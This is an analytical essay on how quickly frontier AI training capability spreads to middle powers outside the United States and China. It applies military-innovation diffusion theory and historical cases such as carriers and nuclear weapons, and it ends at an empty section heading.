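# How quickly frontier AI capability spreads to states beyond the United States and China

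## What it means for another country to reach the frontier

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write, translate, program and answer scientific questions, whereas older AI systems did one job each. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the leading models, with China some months behind. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index updated in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that these two countries also hold ninety percent of the computing power that frontier AI needs. Governments elsewhere have responded with "sovereign AI" projects. CNAS counts 184 of these, which it defines as government-backed efforts with material public money in domestic computing, models or data. Published views differ widely on whether any of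 these states could train a model close to the frontier, partly because writers mean different things by having one.

### The stages of making a model

A large model is a network of numerical weights, or parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, and training sets their values. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than a hundred independent experts, developers first gather text, images and code from across the internet. They then remove duplicates and harmful material and put the rest into a standard form. People do much of this work.

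In the next stage, pre-training, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights whenever it gets something wrong. This takes a leading developer weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge. Researchers measure the size of the effort by training compute, the total number of calculations, in floating-point operations (FLOP).

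South Korea's A.X K1 model is a small, well-documented case. A consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom trained it with government support. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at any one step, and its training corpus holds about ten trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). According to CNAS, the consortium started with 1,024 Nvidia chips, ended with 1,536, and spent about 73 days on pre-training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token. If training made one pass through the corpus, it used 6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13, or roughly 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

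In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on selected examples (fine-tuning) and by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that human raters prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates this stage as heavy on labour and moderate on compute, based on evidence up to December 2025. The compute rating may already be out of date. Leicht (2026), a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says in *The Moonshot* that training at scale, including post-training, has become much more expensive since 2025.

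Then the developer adds an interface, filters and tools, and puts the system to use. Each answer to a user requires further computation, called inference. Newer "reasoning" models use more of it because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) points out that the cost of inference grows with the number of users, while the cost of training does not. A country of five million people that wants its own frontier model therefore faces the same training cost as a country of three hundred million.

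That cost also includes more than the final training run. Leicht argues that reports of a Chinese model costing a few million dollars to train may be accurate about the final run but still mislead, because a developer also needs computing power for earlier experiments and for the in-house coding agents that speed up its research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. One shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This helps developers who are behind but does little for the leader, because it requires a stronger model to exist already.

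### Four ways to have a capability

A state that trains a model from scratch, as South Korea did with A.X K1, holds weights that no foreign company controls and has people who know how to make the next version. CNAS counted 21 such projects in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024, and describes all of them as below the frontier. Pessimistic assessments refer to this level of capability. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) finds no state outside the United States and China on a credible path to independent frontier capability.

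Adapting a foreign open-weight model, whose trained parameters anybody can download, is much cheaper than pre-training a new one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state can fine-tune such a model on its own languages, laws or medical records for single-digit millions of dollars. Llama, from the American company Meta, is the base for 14 of the 25 national model projects that disclose what they build on, according to CNAS. Most of the ability in a model built on Llama comes from pre-training that Meta paid for. Counting national models therefore makes capability appear to spread much faster than counting pre-training runs does.

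Some governments run an open-weight model on hardware they control, without adapting it. The Chinese firm Zhipu AI sells foreign governments a package of models and on-site machines, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya among the countries that can host AI locally this way while still depending on Chinese technology. Woodward and Rogoyski call running a model on state-controlled hardware "inference sovereignty" and estimate that it costs tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. They judge that since the July 2026 release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, a state's fallback may be a capable general-purpose system.

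A country can rent access to frontier AI with almost no preparation. A ministry or company pays to use a closed model online and gets capabilities at or near the frontier within months of their first appearance. The supplier or its government can also withdraw that access. In June 2026, a US order cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models.

The sentence "Kenya will have near-frontier AI by the end of 2027" is already close to true if "have" means rent. If it means run a model, the claim depends on a hardware purchase, and if it means adapt one, on a modest budget and some good engineers. If it means train one, the claim is very unlikely to be true. Published forecasts can seem to conflict in the same way, but the following three are compatible because they concern different levels. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that countries outside the leading two can compete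 and even lead in fitting frontier AI into governments and economies, which they can do with rented models. Leicht's *The Moonshot* argues that in a world where the frontier is decisive, a state either owns a frontier system or is at the mercy of those who do. His *Import Imperatives* recommends combining domestic models below the frontier with several import deals for top-level inference.

Some real disagreement remains after separating claims about training frontier models from claims about other goals. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of states could train a frontier model together even though none could keep up alone. But much of the official optimism about sovereign AI is about being able to run, modify and govern a model at home, which CNAS reports is how most countries understand sovereignty over models. A government can fully meet that goal without anyone in the country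 having learned to train a large model.

### Where authors draw the lines

Here, a middle power is a state other than the United States and China that has an advanced or large economy and could plausibly try to build its own large models. Authors differ on which states qualify. Leicht, quoted in Fortune (2026), includes most advanced economies apart from the leading two. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) call the term contested and don't require wealth, so they include Kenya and Nigeria. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a market or regulator that developers must take into account. Abecassis and colleagues prefer the term "AI bridge powers" for states that have real talent and computing power but lack the scale to sustain frontier development on their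 own.

The last two definitions are a problem for forecasting because a state that reached the frontier would no longer count as a middle power. Under these definitions, "No middle power has a frontier developer" is always true.

Whether France and Canada have reached the frontier depends on the definition used. Schwab and colleagues set the threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, the figure in California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier models. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates put their compute below that threshold. Schwab and colleagues therefore treat the two countries as boundary cases and keep them among the middle powers. By the same rule of thumb as before, A.X K1 used about a fiftieth of the required compute. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* has a looser test, a place among the world's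 top 200 models, which France, Canada, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel all meet alongside the United States and China. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply-chain chokepoints, uses the term more loosely still and counts 164 "frontier models" for 2025 alone. Chinese organisations released 79 of those, American ones 68, and organisations elsewhere 17. The current literature therefore gives different answers on whether other countries already make frontier models, though the researchers probably agree on the facts.

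A near-frontier model is one that matches what the best public model could do no more than twelve months earlier. The definition refers to public models because outsiders cannot test the ones developers use only internally. The twelve-month limit is a convention, and a generous one. Woodward and Rogoyski, though pessimistic, write that "a determined state can always build last year's model", which comes close to saying that any determined state can be near-frontier. Their evidence does not support a claim as strong as "always". They cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls to about 35 percent of its original level after one year, so last year's frontier model is cheaper to build than this year's but still very expensive. A state would have to wait three or four years for large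 savings.

A country's lag at a given level of capability is the time between the first model anywhere to reach that level and the country's own first model to reach it. If the first model to achieve some score appeared in January and the country's first model to match it appeared in September, the lag is eight months. If the country has not yet matched the score, we know only that its lag is at least the time since January. News reports usually give one figure, based on a country's best model. For example, Calcalist, an Israeli newspaper, put Israel 11.6 months behind based on a single model from AI21 Labs.

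### A question that could be settled

With these terms, forecasters who disagree can pose a question and later check the answer. By 31 December 2028, or another date fixed in advance, will an organisation headquartered outside the United States and China have released a model that it pre-trained from scratch and that scores at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best model publicly available twelve months before its release?

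The headquarters rule is meant to capture who controls the model. Google DeepMind's London staff do not qualify the United Kingdom, because an American parent company owns the weights. A joint project of several states would count as a yes overall, though each member might not be able to keep and use the weights if the partnership broke up. The "pre-trained from scratch" requirement excludes a fine-tuned Llama but allows a model trained partly on a stronger model's outputs, so a country could still qualify partly through distillation.

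It is harder to settle where training must take place. A developer can rent chips abroad. Abecassis and colleagues would accept this at the start of a joint project, but they warn that it creates vulnerabilities that grow over time. A stricter standard would require the chips to be in the country itself. Requiring domestically designed chips as well would leave almost no candidates, since CNAS finds it hard to imagine any sovereign computing project outside China that is wholly independent of American technology.

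The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, defines the frontier at any date as the highest-scoring model on this index that the public or paying customers can use. Release dates alone would be a poor substitute, because a developer may release a cheap small model and a top one in the same month. As the audit acknowledges, developers know the benchmarks when they train, and a model built to do well on them can score higher than its practical usefulness warrants. Training compute avoids that problem, but outsiders usually have to estimate it, and a given amount yields more capability every year.

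As the question is worded, a country reaches the frontier by releasing a single frontier model. Abecassis and colleagues set a stricter standard for a "frontier AI state", which must be able to develop, deploy and continuously advance such models by itself. A country could meet the first standard and, within a year, fail the second.

### Relative and absolute capability

Near-frontier status measures how far a country's best models are behind the world's best, which keep improving. For some purposes that distance hardly matters, because the risk depends on whether a model has passed a fixed threshold of capability. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the danger to others is the same whether the world's best model is slightly better or vastly better.

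*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why a country can reach a fixed level of performance without reaching the frontier. Chips get cheaper per calculation and algorithms need fewer calculations, so the price of any fixed performance falls. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. More actors can therefore afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. The same budget also buys a higher level, which the paper calls the performance effect, and this helps the biggest spender too.

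A country can reach a given level of AI capability even while falling further behind the leader. The performance that i dollars of training compute buy in year t, f_t(i), rises over time for any fixed i. A follower with budget i passes a fixed threshold P as soon as f_t(i) ≥ P, regardless of the leader's budget, I. The gap between them, f_t(I) − f_t(i), can widen in the meantime, particularly if I grows faster than i, as Pilz and colleagues say it historically has. For example, if a dangerous capability begins at 120 on some scale, and over three years the leader climbs from 110 to 170 and the follower from 90 to 130, the follower passes the threshold even though its deficit doubles from 20 points to 40.

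The model is conceptual, and its curves are illustrative. It initially assumes that everyone benefits from efficiency gains, but leading companies keep some of their methods secret, which slows the follower's progress and delays the crossing. The date of a crossing is also hard to predict because real-world abilities can appear abruptly even when measured performance improves smoothly.

The number of models above a fixed legal compute threshold can rise quickly while the number near the frontier barely changes. In April 2025, about two public models had been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. When the paper counts only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date, its median forecast stays at 14 to 16 a year. Training compute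 for frontier models has grown four to five times a year, a pace at which the largest run grows tenfold in about eighteen months. A French or Korean model could therefore cross California's threshold in 2028 and still be further from the frontier than its predecessor was in 2025.

Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments' AI testing bodies jointly tested whether Kimi K3 could break into a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Kimi K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the best closed models managed on about twenty. Kimi K3 was well behind by the relative measure, but in absolute terms it could carry out a complete intrusion into a weakly defended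 network without human help, and any state with enough hardware could download and run it.

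## A theory of which states adopt a costly innovation

Very few of the states that can run Kimi K3 could have made it. Political scientists have seen a similar pattern with weapons. After the Second World War, several navies acquired aircraft carriers, but hardly any learned to fight with them as the American fleet did. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain this pattern in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His theory is about armed forces, so it needs some adjustment to apply to AI laboratories.

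### Money and organisation

The theory covers major military innovations, meaning large changes in how leading armed forces fight. A new machine counts only if armed forces also reorganise around it. Horowitz times adoption from the "demonstration point", when a first user makes the innovation's potential reasonably clear to others, as the United States did with the atomic bomb at Hiroshima. After that, two factors mostly determine which states adopt the innovation.

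One is financial intensity, the amount of money that adoption takes. Horowitz judges it mainly by the cost per unit of hardware. He also counts a technology with a civilian market as less financially intense than a purely military one, because commercial buyers share the cost of development. Suicide bombing is at the cheap extreme. *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations* (Horowitz 2010), which extends the theory to terrorist groups, cites a cost of $150 per bomb.

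The other is organizational capital, an institution's ability to change how it recruits, trains and works. It is hard to observe, and if adoption itself counted as proof of it, the theory could never be wrong. Horowitz therefore wants it measured just before the innovation appeared, and he uses three measures. The first is how broadly an institution defines its main job, or "critical task". The US Army in Vietnam, for example, identified its job with overwhelming firepower and so had trouble taking up counterinsurgency. The second is how much the institution spends on experiments. The third is its age, on the view that vested interests build up over time. The Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review* of his work explains that, for armed forces, he counts age from the last change of regime or defeat in a major war. To estimate how much organizational capital an innovation requires,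 he looks at how much its first user had.

State *s* can successfully adopt innovation *i* if it has at least as much money (F_s ≥ F_i) and organizational capital (O_s ≥ O_i) as the innovation requires. Both conditions must hold, so a surplus of money does not make up for a weak organization. A state that meets only one condition may still try, but the theory predicts that it will fail.

Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Emerging Technology + International Security*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lays out the four combinations of high and low:

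| Money required | Organisational change required | Speed of spread | Effect on the balance of power | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Fast | Small and short-lived | Chemical warfare |
| High | Low | Medium | Favours states that are already powerful | Nuclear weapons |
| Low | High | Medium | Threatens established powers | Blitzkrieg, suicide bombing |
| High | High | Slow | Large and long-lasting | Carrier warfare |

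A high price helps states that are already rich. High organisational demands particularly hurt established powers, because they have the most invested in the old methods. These demands also give whoever succeeds first a longer lead, because rivals cannot simply buy what they lack. Latecomers also have some advantages. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Germany gained on Britain when Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* made older ships obsolete, partly because Germany had no large fleet of older ships to give up.

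States that do not adopt an innovation can ally with a state that has, develop a counter to it, or stay neutral. Most countries responded to aircraft carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. Many that could have built nuclear weapons relied on American ones instead and accepted alliance obligations in return.

### Training a frontier model by the same test

Training a frontier model is expensive, but "cost per unit" is a poor measure of that expense. Nearly all of the cost falls on the first copy, and further copies of the weights cost almost nothing, whereas a second aircraft carrier costs about as much as the first. A small state therefore cannot buy a small amount of frontier training the way it could buy two submarines where a larger state buys twenty. Anyone who obtains the weights without training the model avoids most of the cost.

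Horowitz argues that a state can invest in a nuclear programme gradually, over decades, and the result will still matter, which is not true of a battleship or a carrier. Near-frontier models are like battleships in this respect, because a government that spread its training budget over ten years would finish with a model far behind the frontier. Fixed dangerous capabilities are closer to the nuclear case, since a state can still reach them by spending slowly.

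Civilian demand lowers the burden for the leading companies, whose customers and investors pay for training. It also puts chips and cloud computing on the open market. Its benefit to followers is less clear. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, gives the example of the railway, which commerce spread so quickly that no army could keep an advantage in it. But railways had to be built where they were used, so Prussian demand paid for Prussian track, whereas a company in Lyon can use a model that runs in Virginia. Its subscription helps to pay for the American developer's next training run, and a French developer with a weaker model has to find customers with a particular reason to prefer it, such as a rule about where data may go. Civilian demand spreads the use of AI quickly but does much less to spread training, and it may even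 widen the budget gap between leaders and followers. Even after allowing for civilian demand, frontier training still counts as financially intense.

The organisational demand is harder to assess, because the theory assumes an old institution with established habits. An air force run by fighter pilots has reasons to resist drones, but a new AI laboratory has no such established group. Age may indicate obstacles to change, but it doesn't measure skill, so the age measure would wrongly credit a start-up founded last month with plenty of organisational capital.

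Horowitz's method of judging an innovation's demands by its first user works better. OpenAI was not quite seven years old when it released ChatGPT in November 2022, and building AI systems was nearly all it did. That suggests the innovation is demanding and favours young institutions with few other commitments. But Google, which was founded in 1998 and has an advertising business to protect, also makes frontier models, so age is at most a handicap.

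A government-backed project needs most of the country's best chips for months, when every university and ministry would like a share. It also has to pay engineers far above civil-service scales and keep its funding after an expensive experiment fails. For SK Telecom, the company behind A.X K1, Horowitz's question about critical tasks is whether the firm treats model training as part of its main job or as a sideline to running a telephone network.

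Both requirements are high for training a frontier model, as they are for carrier warfare. The theory therefore predicts that the capability will spread slowly and that the first movers will keep a long lead.

### Where talent fits

Horowitz defines organizational capital to include the education and training that an institution gives its members, so skilled people could count as part of it. But the reviewer for the Yale Review of International Studies objects that none of his three measures captures how well educated a country's workforce is.

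Horowitz's own account of al-Qaeda also suggests treating know-how separately. Before its 1998 attacks on American embassies in East Africa, the group had money, weapons and committed members, and it was young enough to have few habits to unlearn. It still sent operatives to Hezbollah, which had pioneered suicide attacks, to learn how to carry them out. Horowitz separately hypothesizes that a group is more likely to adopt an innovation if it has more ties to other groups, at least one of which has already adopted it. The nearest equivalent in AI is a researcher who has worked on a large training run and then moves.

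Talent works better as a third variable for forecasting, because a forecaster can count experienced researchers before a project begins, whereas organizational capital tends to become visible only once the project has succeeded or failed. The variables overlap, since a rich state can hire researchers from abroad, but hiring a hundred people who already know how to work together is much harder.

### A rich state with weak laboratories, and the reverse

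The theory predicts that a state with oil revenue and large data centres, but no laboratory that has ever trained a large model, will fail to train one or give up and rely on others. Similarly, the Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and never managed it. Waiting may not help the state either. The organisational requirement may fall as AI systems take over more of the engineering, but nobody has measured how fast.

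Now take a poorer state with several excellent laboratories and a tenth of the money that today's frontier model costs. Time is on its side, at least for fixed levels of capability. If costs follow the eight-month halving that Woodward and Rogoyski cite for compute, a developer with budget *b* can match a model that cost *F* after

8 × log₂(F / b) months.

A state with a tenth of the money would trail the frontier by about 27 months. It would pass any fixed threshold that today's frontier models have passed, but with that delay it would miss the twelve-month standard for a near-frontier model. Cheaper chips would shorten the lag, and secrecy at the leading companies would lengthen it.

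The poorer state can also seek foreign investment, since money is easier to move across borders than a working laboratory. Investors may take control in exchange, as Google did when it bought the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014. The two imaginary states could also work together, with one providing money and the other researchers. The theory gives some support to joint projects of the kind that Abecassis and colleagues propose, but it also gives a reason for caution, because the partners have to build an organisation that neither had before.

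States that don't develop frontier AI have options similar to those of states that didn't adopt earlier innovations. They can ally, by negotiating access to American or Chinese models. They can counter, by hardening their networks against AI-assisted attacks or by using their control of something the leaders need, as the Netherlands might with its chipmaking machines. Neutrality would mean buying from both sides. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) comes close to this when it advises middle powers to preserve a choice between the United States and China, without attempting self-sufficiency or cutting useful partnerships. Staying out is also less of a disadvantage than it was with carriers, at least while access lasts, because states can rent the use of AI models, which navies could not do with carriers.

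### Unable or unwilling

A state may lack an innovation because it never tried to get it. The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli made this objection in a long dispute with Horowitz over suicide bombing. Horowitz had inferred from data on 233 terrorist groups that less flexible organisations were less likely to adopt the tactic. In *The spread of military innovations* (2014), Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the case and concluded that it does not support the theory.

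They object partly to how Horowitz measured a group's age. He subtracted its founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and lasted a single year counted as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide attacks, 18 formed after the attacks of September 2001. Gilli and Gilli (2015) argue in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* that those groups may have adopted the tactic because the world after 2001 produced groups that wanted to use it, regardless of how flexible they were. They also dispute the assumption that every group had the same interest in the tactic. When they added a measure of how mechanised each group's enemy was, as a stand-in for incentive, Horowitz's variable lost statistical significance in seven of nine models. Horowitz replied that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so the number of armoured vehicles an army has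 is a poor guide to their motives. That is a fair objection to the stand-in, but it does not fix the age measure. Gilli and Gilli accept that organisation matters for military innovation in general.

The same problem arises with states. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite having one of the world's poorest economies, while South Korea, which is far richer, dropped its programme once American protection made one less necessary. The Journal of Politics blog's *Arms and the Disadvantage of Technological Backwardness* reports that since at least 1850 non-Western countries have generally adopted new arms faster than other new technology. This is evidence against Horowitz's view that commercial technologies spread faster than military ones. Fear of other states is a plausible explanation, but his theory deliberately leaves it out, because it addresses whether states are able to adopt an innovation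 and takes their wish to do so as given.

The absence of a Dutch or Australian frontier model is therefore weak evidence about what those countries could do. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models may provide a better test, because it gave governments a new reason to try. If countries that had never seriously tried come within a year of the frontier by 2028 on moderate budgets, then they had mostly lacked the will, whereas if they are still two years behind after spending heavily, they lacked the capacity.

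### Knowledge that does not travel

Horowitz argues that most of the difficulty lies in using an innovation, and has written that copying specific technologies is not hard. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that it lies in producing the technology. Their argument applies more directly to training AI models, which is a production problem.

They argue that imitation saves time and money only under two conditions. The follower must be able to acquire the skills and facilities to use foreign knowledge fairly easily, and it must obtain that knowledge before it goes out of date. Both conditions held for industrial states around 1900, but neither holds for advanced weapons now. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and each addition creates new ways for the parts to interfere with one another. Engineers learn to manage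 this by testing and tinkering, so much of what they know is tacit, meaning that they could not write it down. This knowledge is also spread across thousands of people, so a spy or a defector can carry away only a fragment.

As evidence, Gilli and Gilli compare two cases. Germany matched the *Dreadnought* within three to five years. China took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for stealth aircraft. After two decades of work, it had a fighter that they still judged inferior to the American F-22. Even the original maker can lose tacit knowledge. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to relearn how to make a material for its nuclear warheads, because almost all the staff who knew the process had left.

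Some of this fits frontier models well. A published paper may describe a model's architecture without revealing which data mixtures its makers tried and abandoned, or how they kept a training run going when chips failed. But there are large differences. A thief who steals a jet's blueprints still has to build a factory, while stolen weights perform exactly as the originals do, even if the thief has learned nothing about making the next version. Stealth aircraft also require machine tools and test ranges with no civilian use, whereas developers train models on chips that thousands of companies buy. This is more like industry in the early twentieth century, when car makers could switch to making aircraft engines within a year. Small defects also tend to do less harm in AI. Three screws protruding an eighth of an inch can spoil a stealth aircraft, but a model trained on somewhat worse data is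 usually only somewhat worse.

China's record is the strongest reason not to apply Gilli and Gilli's argument to AI unchanged. China was still struggling with jet engines after twenty years, but it is only months behind in frontier AI models. Gilli and Gilli could answer that China's large AI industry already gave it the capacity to absorb others' discoveries, a capacity few middle powers have. Their case, stealth, was also an extreme one. Horowitz had already described it in 2018 as an outlier, uniquely difficult to copy compared with other military technologies of the past few centuries.

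Their account suggests that money and published methods will not be enough for anyone outside the United States and China to have a near-frontier model by the end of 2028. If anyone does succeed, it should be a laboratory that has already trained several generations of models. A well-funded newcomer succeeding within two years of its founding would be strong evidence against their account, unless it had hired most of its staff from a leading company.

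### Commercial AI and fast followers

Horowitz's 2018 article raises a much more optimistic possibility for followers. He compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which made many other technologies possible, and reasons that if militarily useful AI grows out of commercial products, it will spread quickly because companies copy one another for profit and researchers publish their work. Being first would then bring only a brief advantage. He names Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore as places whose companies could become leaders or at least fast followers.

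However, he wrote that if the computing power needed to create new algorithms stays beyond companies in most countries, AI would spread only through trade, agreements between governments, or espionage, and could help the rich get richer. Military systems without a civilian counterpart, such as software that coordinates a whole battle, would also be hard to copy.

Horowitz was writing about narrow AI, systems built for a single task such as playing Go. General-purpose models have since made his condition about computing power decisive for training. Use of these models has spread much as he thought commercial AI might, partly because, as he also noted, a trained algorithm needs far less computing power to run than to create.

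His optimistic case would gain support if privately funded developers in several more countries came close to the frontier and their lags kept shrinking. New entrants that depended on government deals or stolen weights would fit his pessimistic case.

### If use matters more than invention

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the country that gains the most power from a general-purpose technology is the one that spreads it most widely through its economy, not necessarily the one that invents it. Such technologies improve productivity in many industries but take decades to do so. In his view, spreading them depends more on training large numbers of ordinary engineers than on having the best scientists. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine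 tools and interchangeable parts across its industries and pulled ahead.

Applied to AI, Ding's argument supports Leicht and Ball's case for competing over adaptation. It also fits evidence that the states that invent the most AI are not necessarily the ones that use it most. The newsletter The Scaffold reports Microsoft data from January 2026 in which the United States ranked 24th, with 28.3 percent of working-age people using generative AI, while the United Arab Emirates led with 64 percent and Singapore followed with 60.9 percent. These figures are only loosely relevant to Ding's argument because they don't distinguish between asking a chatbot for a recipe and redesigning a factory's production around AI.

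A supplier can switch off a rented AI model, which is an important difference from Ding's historical cases. Once American workshops had machine tools and people who could run them, nobody abroad could switch the tools off. Ding's view would gain support if, over the next decade, AI raised growth as much in countries with many capable engineers but no frontier developer as in countries that have one. It would lose support if the owners of the best models kept them for themselves or charged enough to capture most of the gains.

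Ding's argument could affect who trains near-frontier models by 2028, although it is not a direct forecast of that. A finance minister who found it convincing would spend the money on engineers and access agreements instead of a training run.

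## How fast earlier technologies spread between states

The four innovations on which Horowitz tested his theory spread at very different speeds. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought* entered service in 1906, and by the end of 1914 about ten navies had a ship of that type. Brazil got its first in January 1910, years before France, Italy or Russia, because it ordered the ship from a British yard. It was still far from being able to build one itself. A forecaster who counted only the states that built their own dreadnoughts would leave out both Brazil and Argentina.

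Aircraft carriers spread more slowly. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* recounts that the British navy invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a source of spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield. Military Strategy Magazine's *War on the Waves* reports that the three navies diverged between the wars despite having similar technology. According to *Passing the Baton* (2014), the American carrier fleet was larger than all others combined by the summer of 1945, and still was seven decades later. By 2018, China's navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades and, in Horowitz's judgement, was only starting to become competent.

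More states acquired aircraft carriers than kept the skill to operate them. Canada, Australia and the Netherlands all ran British-built carriers after the Second World War and later gave them up. The Atlantic Council's *A thought experiment in bureaucratic rivalries, foregone technologies, and alternative histories* lists seven states that fly fixed-wing aircraft from ships: Brazil, China, France, Italy, Russia, Spain and the United States. The list omits India, which has flown jets from carriers since the 1960s, and Britain, which has since resumed flying them. A century after the invention, a fair count is eight or nine states, depending on whether Brazil counts, since the paper calls its place tenuous.

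Suicide attacks are cheap, yet only 41 of the 233 terrorist groups in Horowitz's data had adopted them by about 2006, more than two decades after Hezbollah did. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of his book, Horowitz argues that older groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA refused because of how much they would have had to change. Gilli and Gilli objected that some of the other groups may not have wanted the tactic.

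### Nuclear weapons

Ten states have built nuclear weapons. The United States tested one in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Israel probably had a usable weapon by 1967, although it has never confirmed this. India tested a device in 1974. South Africa built six bombs from about 1979 and later took them apart. Pakistan could assemble one by the late 1980s, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

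Five states built nuclear weapons in the first two decades and five in the six decades since. Horowitz argues, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly, that programmes became cheaper over that time as information spread and more scientists gained nuclear experience. Yet adoption slowed, when it should have sped up if cost and know-how had set the pace.

Nuclear weapons spread more slowly than many people expected. In March 1963, when four states had the bomb, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. In 1975 there were seven, counting Israel. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found persistent errors, most of them too pessimistic.

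Kennedy, though, expected those numbers "unless we are successful" in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, and governments then spent decades trying to stop it, partly through the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. His forecast may have been a reasonable guess at what would have happened without those efforts. Any AI forecast that governments act on will be hard to judge for the same reason.

One idea behind high forecasts of nuclear proliferation was a "technological imperative", the belief that a state that can build the bomb eventually will. Meyer (1984), in *The Dynamics of Nuclear Proliferation*, tested this with a statistical model of why particular countries became nuclear powers when they did. The results contradicted the idea, because political and military factors accounted for countries' decisions, including those to abstain.

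States stopped short of nuclear weapons for different reasons, and of the six described here, only Libya clearly lacked the ability to build them. Libya tried for about three decades and bought centrifuge parts on the black market, but never came close. Sweden had the expertise and seriously studied building a bomb, but dropped the idea in the 1960s. West Germany and Japan could have built one but had American protection. Taiwan shut down a research reactor in 1988 because the United States insisted. Israel bombed and destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and war and inspectors ended the rest of Iraq's programme a decade later.

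Some states deliberately stop just short of building nuclear weapons. Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, calls this hedging and treats it as one of four ways to pursue nuclear weapons. He argues that the choice among them affects a state's chance of success. A count of nuclear weapons leaves out states that hedge. The AI equivalent would be a country that keeps training mid-sized models so that it could scale up later if it had to.

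The mix of motives is different for AI. No treaty forbids a state to train a large model, and a government that tries is risking money, whereas Iraq's nuclear programme risked an air raid. More states should therefore be willing to train a model than were willing to build a bomb. But reliable access to American models can remove the motive to train one, much as American protection removed Japan's motive to build a bomb. The American cut-off of June 2026 made that access look less reliable.

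Political scientists have tried to separate these influences statistically. Singh and Way (2004), in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation*, built a data set that records whether each country has explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. They analysed it with hazard models, which estimate a country's chance of reaching each of these stages in a given year if it has not already done so. Jo and Gartzke (2007) distinguished opportunity from willingness and found that technical capacity and security threats both helped to predict which states started a programme. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, list the factors that such research had by then linked to the pursuit of nuclear weapons: the security environment, alliances with great powers, technological resources and a wish for regional status.

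Ability and choice also affect each other. *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analyses more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements and finds that countries that receive peaceful nuclear help are more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they face a security threat. A state that already has some of the necessary technology and knowledge for other reasons needs to do less to build a bomb when a threat arises.

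Montgomery and Sagan (2009), in *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, find five serious problems in the literature behind these results, two of which affect any attempt to estimate a yearly rate from it. The dates on which programmes began and ended are ambiguous, and researchers rarely check whether their findings hold under other plausible dates. The studies also overlook motives that are hard to quantify, such as prestige and the power of bureaucracies, and often measure the ones they include poorly.

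There are also very few cases. When a team at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States tested its model of proliferation, so few states were in any stage of the process that the team also had to test the model's predictions for past years. The team conceded that the final versions of the model were not perfectly calibrated.

### Civilian technologies

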